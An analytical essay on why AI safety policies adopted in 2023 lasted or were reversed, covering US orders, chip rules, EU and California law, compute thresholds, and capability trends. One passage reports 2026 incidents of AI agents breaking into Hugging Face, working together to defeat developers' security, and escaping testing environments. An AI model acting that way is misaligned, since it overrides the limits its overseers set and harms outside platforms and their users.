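American officials have used the rivalry with China to justify opposite decisions. The chip rule was meant to keep advanced chips and model weights away from adversaries. Commerce dropped it as "ill-conceived and counterproductive", saying it wanted the United States to stay at the forefront of AI. In November 2026 it issued a new rule with the same rivalry in mind. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres providing significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China are now subject to a licence requirement. The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for chips and extends them to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, with an exclusion for American-owned buyers. The rivalry can't predict much about policy, because it fits the adoption, abandonment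 and partial replacement of the same rule.

China is the case that separates the effect of competition from the effect of surprise. It faces the same competition and wrote its rules in the same months of 2023, but it kept them.

The timing in Washington doesn't fit well either. Kraus describes how R1, a strong model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, alarmed American investors in January 2025. But Republicans had promised the previous summer to repeal Biden's order, and Trump revoked it on the day DeepSeek released R1, a week before the stock market panic. DeepSeek may have hardened opinion afterwards.

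Concerns about competition are also hard to distinguish from concerns about cost. The executives who objected to the May 2026 order had money at stake, while another client note, Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, attributes the delay to concerns about American competitiveness. Companies that dislike a rule have good reason to argue that it would hurt competitiveness.

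Of the four explanations, a hostile new government that could act alone best accounts for what happened in the United States, and it covers the chip rule as well as Biden's order. It doesn't explain why Anthropic loosened its policy or why the EU postponed its high-risk rules. Those need other causes, such as commercial rivalry for Anthropic and late preparation for the EU.

### When surprise chooses the instrument

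Comparing orders with orders and laws with laws seems the fair way to test for surprise, but it can hide part of the effect. Suppose that executive orders last 20 percent of the time and statutes 80 percent, whether or not anyone was surprised. In calm years governments use each half the time, so 50 percent of their measures last. After a surprise they are in a hurry, and three quarters of what they adopt is orders. Now only 35 percent last:

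0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 80% = 35%

Surprise has caused a drop of 15 percentage points, but a researcher who looked only within each instrument would find no difference and might conclude that surprise was harmless.

Only two of the ten measures from 2023 are statutes or regulations, compared with three of the four adopted measures in the calmer group, which is roughly what one would expect if surprise made policy fragile. The individual cases are less convincing. Republicans controlled the House of Representatives, so Biden would probably have needed an executive order even with years to prepare. Sunak had a majority and could have legislated, but he said that he did not want to rush to regulate. Setting up an institute to study the models first was a deliberate choice as well as a quick one. In Brussels, surprise had the opposite effect, because it led to rules for general-purpose models being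 added to a statute already in progress.

Surprise may therefore still have mattered, even though the type of policy instrument explains much of the fragility. But there is little direct evidence that the hurry of 2023 led anyone to choose an executive order or a voluntary commitment over a law they could have passed.

### Three published verdicts

Leicht concluded in December 2024 that the policy window of 2023 had been "too small for the ambitions thrown at it". He thought advocates had asked too early for rules on dangers that did not yet exist. Such rules impose burdens at once while their benefits come later, if at all. Opponents get organised in the meantime, and warnings that don't come true make the next warning less credible. He would have put more effort into institutions such as the testing institutes, which provoke less opposition and can build a reputation before the next window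 opens.

Two years later this holds up fairly well for the United States. The institute outlived the order, and it was ready to sign testing agreements with three more companies when alarm returned in 2026. But Leicht also expected established institutions to have a lot of influence by then. Under the White House order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, and the institute's parent agency, NIST, is only one of several bodies the planners must consult. Leicht also listed California's failed safety bill of 2024 among the defeats and expected stronger opposition next time, but California passed a milder law within a year. He doubted the reach of the binding European rules, which now have an enforcer that has sent formal questions to the leading developers.

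Events also partly tested his advice to wait until the risks were more tangible. By June 2026 a model with alarming hacking abilities existed, but the federal order it prompted was voluntary, limited to cyber risk, and no stronger than Biden's.

In an August 2025 article for the legal affairs site Lawfare, Kraus described a general retreat from AI safety among liberal democracies. His account of the mood that year is convincing. His examples go well beyond the 2023 measures. NATO, for instance, went from planning a certification standard for responsible AI to accepting some extra risk to adopt new technology faster. But his evidence mostly concerns what leaders emphasised, which can change faster than law. The EU's duties on general-purpose models had started nine days before his article appeared.

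The breadth of the retreat counts against the argument that surprise made policy fragile. If the liability directive and other ideas older than ChatGPT suffered setbacks in the same year, a broad political shift explains more of the retreat than the surprise of 2023 does.

Gaikwad and colleagues come closest to explaining the record by the form of the policies. In a short passage of their November 2026 paper, they compare American, European and Canadian cases and conclude that a policy instrument's form determines how long its protections last. They write that inventories ordered by the executive came quickly and lasted, the executive's duty to notify people came quickly but was then removed, and statutory protections came slowly but lasted.

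The first two patterns weaken the conclusion, because both measures began as executive instructions and only one lasted. The measures differed in content, since an inventory helps the government manage its own systems and a notice gives an outsider a reason to complain. Congress's decision to put inventories into law partly supports the argument, though the postponed European rules and the replaced Colorado law count against it. Form clearly matters, but it is too strong to say that it decides whether a policy lasts.

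### How much ten cases can show

The ten measures are far from independent. Some have shared origins, and the Bletchley statement on testing survived largely because the two institutes did. The November 2024 election alone affected the order, the American institute and the pressure on companies to keep their promises. If Trump had lost, several labels in the table might have changed together.

The labels also involve judgement. When Wang and colleagues scored companies on the White House commitments, two researchers working independently agreed on only 76 percent of yes-or-no questions. Deciding whether a whole institution was "renamed" or "diluted" is harder. A second person labelling the same ten measures would probably disagree with two or three of the labels, which is enough to reverse the comparison with the calmer group.

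More cases would help only if someone recorded the right things about them. In *GPS-BENCH*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,233 laws, orders and other policy texts to test how well AI models predict a policy's outcome and effects. They warn that success and failure are correlated with jurisdiction, so they always report predictions of passage against a baseline for each place. The ten measures from 2023 have the same problem. Both surviving sets of binding rules come from outside the United States, and the only executive order is American, so the effect of the type of measure is hard to separate from the effect of the country.

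Their outcome measure for laws is whether a proposal passes, which leaves out what happens afterwards. A proper test of whether surprise makes policy fragile would need to follow policies in several countries for years after adoption and record how suddenly each problem had come to attention. It would also need to compare policies that faced similar political conditions, such as two orders by the same president, one signed after a shock and one after long preparation, that both later faced the same hostile successor.

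## Whether the policies matched the risk

A measure can last for decades and still be a poor response to the danger that prompted it. *Calibration* is the match between the strength of a policy response and the risk that the evidence supported at the time. It is separate from durability, and the record since 2023 has an example of each combination:

| Outcome | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lasted, well matched | Britain's testing institute | In 2023 nobody knew how dangerous the models were, and the institute was a fairly cheap way to find out |
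| Lasted, badly matched | The threshold of 10^26 operations | State laws still use it, although developers can now build leading models with less |
| Reversed rightly | Anthropic's sixfold safety margin | The company found that it didn't know how to establish one |
| Reversed wrongly | Company reporting under Biden's order | It cost companies little and ended while models were improving quickly |

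Some of these judgements are open to dispute. A company that can't establish a safety margin could train its models more slowly instead of dropping the margin. The 10^26 threshold was a sensible choice in October 2023, but it later became a bad match because training methods improved while the number stayed the same.

### The argument that policy followed surprise

Governments acted in 2023 because ChatGPT and GPT-4 looked like a leap. Models kept improving afterwards, so the risk presumably grew, yet the US federal government removed safeguards in 2025. Relative to the risk, the response was therefore too strong in 2023, too weak in 2025, or both. This mismatch is what one would expect if governments were reacting to how surprising new models were rather than how dangerous they were.

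The argument holds only if capability was the only thing that changed. A government could do less about a stronger model without being inconsistent if it had learned that such models were less dangerous than it had thought, or if its earlier measures had already worked.

### What experts and the public thought

The leap surprised specialists too. In mid-2022 and again in October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives their combined forecast of the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. That year moved from 2060 in the first survey to 2047 in the second, after moving by only about a year between 2016 and 2022.

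The date itself deserves little trust, because the combined answer to a similar-sounding question, about automating every occupation, was 2116. The change between surveys is more informative, because the questions stayed the same. The median researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5 percent in both years, so researchers had changed their minds far more about when powerful AI would arrive than about how dangerous it would be.

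Public concern also jumped, then stayed high. In Pew's surveys, 38 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release. The share was 52 percent in August 2023, 51 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in 2025. So declining public concern was not the reason federal safeguards fell. Politicians may still have turned to other issues, since people can worry about something for years without basing their votes on it.

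### What the capability data show

AI capabilities kept improving, and the pace increased. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years of data as over the two years before, with the speedup starting in April 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the statistical method behind the index, which puts models on one scale even if they never took the same tests.

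METR, a research group that tests AI models, uses a different measure. It estimates the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. GPT-4 managed tasks of about five minutes in 2023, and GPT-5 managed tasks of more than two hours in August 2025. Epoch AI found that progress on this measure sped up by about 40 percent in October 2024.

Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch index. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, reproduces scores from it of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, 140.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and 177.4 for Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The scores rose by about 1.3 points a month from June 2024 to February 2025 and about 1.9 a month over the next 19 months.

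The growth trend in METR's task lengths is more certain than the lengths themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. But a plausible error in the human completion times could make the task lengths 2.3 times too long or too short. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises a more serious objection. He found that, at an 80 percent success rate, task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times those OpenAI had measured in its own work, and 41 times Google's. If he is right, anyone who based a policy on the popular charts would overestimate what AI can do at work, though even his figures show models improving.

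Only some federal safeguards fell in 2025. Companies' reporting duty ended and the rules on government AI lost their discrimination checks, but the testing of new models continued. Protection increased elsewhere, as the EU's duties on model developers began that August and California's governor signed SB 53 in September. The mismatch between policy and risk was mainly at the federal level, and it was clearest for the reporting duty.

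### An illustration of the gap

This illustration uses invented numbers to show how quickly attention and capability can separate. Both start at 100 in December 2023. Attention halves every nine months, while capability rises by three points a month. After *t* months, the gap is:

(100 + 3*t*) − 100 × (1/2)^(*t*/9)

| Date | Attention | Capability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
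| September 2024 | 50 | 127 | 77 |
| June 2025 | 25 | 154 | 129 |
| March 2026 | 12.5 | 181 | 168.5 |
| December 2026 | 6.3 | 208 | 201.8 |

In the first nine months, falling attention causes 50 of the 77 points. In the last nine months, it causes only about six of the 33, because little attention is left by then. Growth in capability causes the rest.

Suppose a frightening new model returns attention to 100 in April 2026. The gap drops from about 172 to 84 but doesn't close, because capability has grown in the meantime. By December, attention has fallen to 54 and the gap is back to 154. A government that acts only when it is alarmed would therefore start further behind each time.

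The size of the gap depends on arbitrary units. The Pew figures also show that concern doesn't decay like this, so the attention column can only represent the time politicians give to a subject. A statute stays in force even when nobody is thinking about it, so a country with good laws could be adequately protected while attention is low.

### Was 2025 a correction?

The other reading is that governments overreacted in 2023 to chatbots that couldn't do much harm, and that Trump corrected the mistake. That year's models caused no catastrophe. Even Amodei, who now wants slower progress, thinks those models were too weak to deceive anyone.

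Some prominent people in technology and politics asked for more evidence at the time, and Casper and colleagues collected several of their statements to argue against them. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote in 2024 that governments should keep the existing rules until they understood what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress told California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the state's first frontier AI bill that year, partly on similar grounds.

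This is a decent argument against strict limits on training or release, but Biden's order set no such limits, and its reporting duty would have produced some of the missing evidence. Trump's stated reasons for revoking the order were innovation and ideological bias, not new findings about weak models.

The most recent evidence before the revocation in January 2025 suggested that AI was improving faster than expected. The mathematician Terence Tao had predicted that the problems in a benchmark called FrontierMath would resist AI for at least several years. A month before the revocation, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25 percent of them, up from 2 percent for earlier models, as Kolt and colleagues recount. Maths scores don't measure danger, but these results were a poor reason to stop asking companies what they planned to train.

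The lack of a disaster isn't very reassuring either. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Kolt and colleagues add that early action can do more good than later, better-informed action, just as closing a border helps most before an epidemic has crossed it. But a government that acts early may get stuck with a bad rule. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) calls this tradeoff an "evidence dilemma" and presents SB 53 as a way to reduce it, because the law makes companies disclose evidence that later policies can use.

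### What the events of 2026 add

Several dangers that had been hypothetical in 2023 became real in 2026. Claude Mythos could find serious software flaws, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In September the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products, and agents working together to defeat their developers' security. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) mentioned dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms.

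Biden's order had named all three kinds of danger, so it is hard to maintain that its authors worried about the wrong things.

Some who had resisted regulation changed their position. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it asked for a stronger law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Newsom, who had wanted empirical evidence in 2024, proposed mandatory testing in November 2026, along with powers to shut down AI systems in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

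But these events don't show that the models of 2023 were dangerous, or that the old measures would have prevented anything. A report to the Commerce Department about a training run would not have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face. Officials in 2023 may also have been right partly by luck, since whether their judgment was well calibrated depends on what they knew then. The events of 2026 do undermine the idea that it was safe to put off the subject until there was plenty of evidence. By the time there was, the federal government had gone without the reports for more than a year.

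### The 10^26 threshold after Biden's order

Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations remained in use after his order ended because California and New York used the same figure to define a frontier model. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer operations than that. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, and many had used considerably fewer. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the figures include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. A commenter there adds that "most" is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more than 10^26.

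That last detail matters because some of SB 53's duties apply to the developer and others to each model. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold. If Anthropic has done so even once, the law covers it, and its revenue is high enough that it must publish a safety framework. According to the National Law Review, a developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified *frontier model*, so the law doesn't require one for a Claude model below the threshold. Anthropic could still publish a report, but the public would again be relying on a voluntary commitment.

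A developer that never crosses the threshold has no duties under the law. According to 凤凰网's account of his article, Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations on one model.

The law prevents one easy way around the threshold by adding the operations used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to those used for the original model. If a developer spends 6 × 10^25 operations on a base model and another 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is over the threshold. However, the definition doesn't mention the computing power used for experiments or for generating training data, which Kaplan considers important uses.

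In 2025 most people expected the opposite problem, that too many models would cross the threshold. The law firm Orrick warned in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that a growing number of developers could cross it as computing grew cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast between 45 and 148 models above the threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. This may still happen. A fixed threshold can catch too many large, harmless models and still miss smaller, dangerous ones.

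Ho and colleagues estimated that training becomes about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a level of ability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 5 × 10^23 three years later, a 216-fold reduction. The estimate is rough, but the problem was foreseeable. In *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, Reuel and Undheim (2024) asked what would happen to the EU's threshold if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power a model needs. They also wrote, incorrectly, that the EU had no way to update the threshold. Newsom objected in his 2024 veto that smaller models might prove just as dangerous as the largest, but a year later he signed a law that relied on training compute.

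Anthropic has wanted since June 2026 to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOPs. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, objects that this would burden smaller companies, and puts leading models at roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Kaplan's disclosure shows that many leading models are much closer to the proposed threshold than that. California's law also protects small companies by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A stronger objection is that the lower threshold would soon be outdated. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of progress.

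### Scheduled review

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027. The law stays in force whatever the review finds. It needs no renewal, so it will not lapse if legislators take no action in an uneventful year.

But the department can only make recommendations. An earlier version of the bill gave a regulator the power to adjust the definitions, but the legislature removed it, and the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes the department's role as offering guidance to the legislature. If legislators act on the January report during 2027, the change would normally take effect in January 2028, more than a year after Kaplan's disclosure. The department accepted public comments for its first report only until June 2026, but it can still consider Kaplan's article because the law requires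 it to assess recent developments.

A regulator that could change the threshold would be faster, but it would also be easier to influence. A governor who disliked the law could have the threshold raised until the law covered nobody. Reuel and Undheim favour adaptive rules but list regulatory capture among the dangers of such rules. As one compromise, the legislature could let the regulator lower the threshold freely but require a vote to raise it.

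Kolt and colleagues also note that most such arrangements don't specify what information should lead to a change. For SB 53, a simple test would be whether any of the ten most capable models on the market falls below the threshold, which would mean the definition has failed at its main purpose.

### Duties triggered by measured capability

A law could instead regulate any model that reaches a certain score on tests of dangerous abilities. This would cover efficient models that fall below a compute threshold, but somebody would have to decide how to measure those abilities.

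In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). Kaplan replied that this leaves out reinforcement learning. According to figures in 凤凰网, GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's index, while o3 had a worse loss of 0.902 but scored 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first. Developers could also make their loss look worse with little harm to their business, because customers don't pay for low loss. To do badly on a broad index of useful abilities, they would have to lie or accept lower sales.

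A broad index has its own problems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A company also can't know a model's score before training it, though it can plan how much compute to use. Under SB 53, the reviewers should favour definitions that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify. Developers can apply a definition based on compute early, but outsiders have difficulty verifying it, as the surprise at Kaplan's figures showed.

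The two triggers work better together. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommended in 2024 that regulators use compute as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, then use evaluations to decide what a developer must do. A filter as low as 10^25 should require little more than a notice and a standard set of tests, which would also address much of Sacks's complaint about cost.

The duties should start when a company first uses a model internally, because the strongest models may not be public. In November 2026 Anthropic had an unreleased model that scored 186.3 on its index, about seven points above its best public model.

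### Permanent testing staff

Yearly reviews and capability triggers both need people who keep measuring models when nobody is alarmed. Without new test results, a review has little to consider, and a trigger is useless if nobody can run the test. Permanent staff should therefore come first among the three remedies. They also respond most directly to the gap in the illustration, since their work doesn't depend on political attention.

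Staff also need access and the freedom to report what they find. METR had unusually good access when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company wanted to keep information from its competitors, which is a legitimate reason, and METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

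A statute could give a public body the right to see the same evidence under a duty of confidentiality and to publish a summary. The American centre lacks both rights and has very little money. California's recommendations of November 2026 come closer, since they would require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. The state has already passed laws to certify independent testing organisations and register AI auditors. But if companies choose and pay the testers, the testers will have a reason to be lenient. METR revealed that Anthropic had removed evidence, which their agreement allowed it to do, and California could give every tester that right by law.
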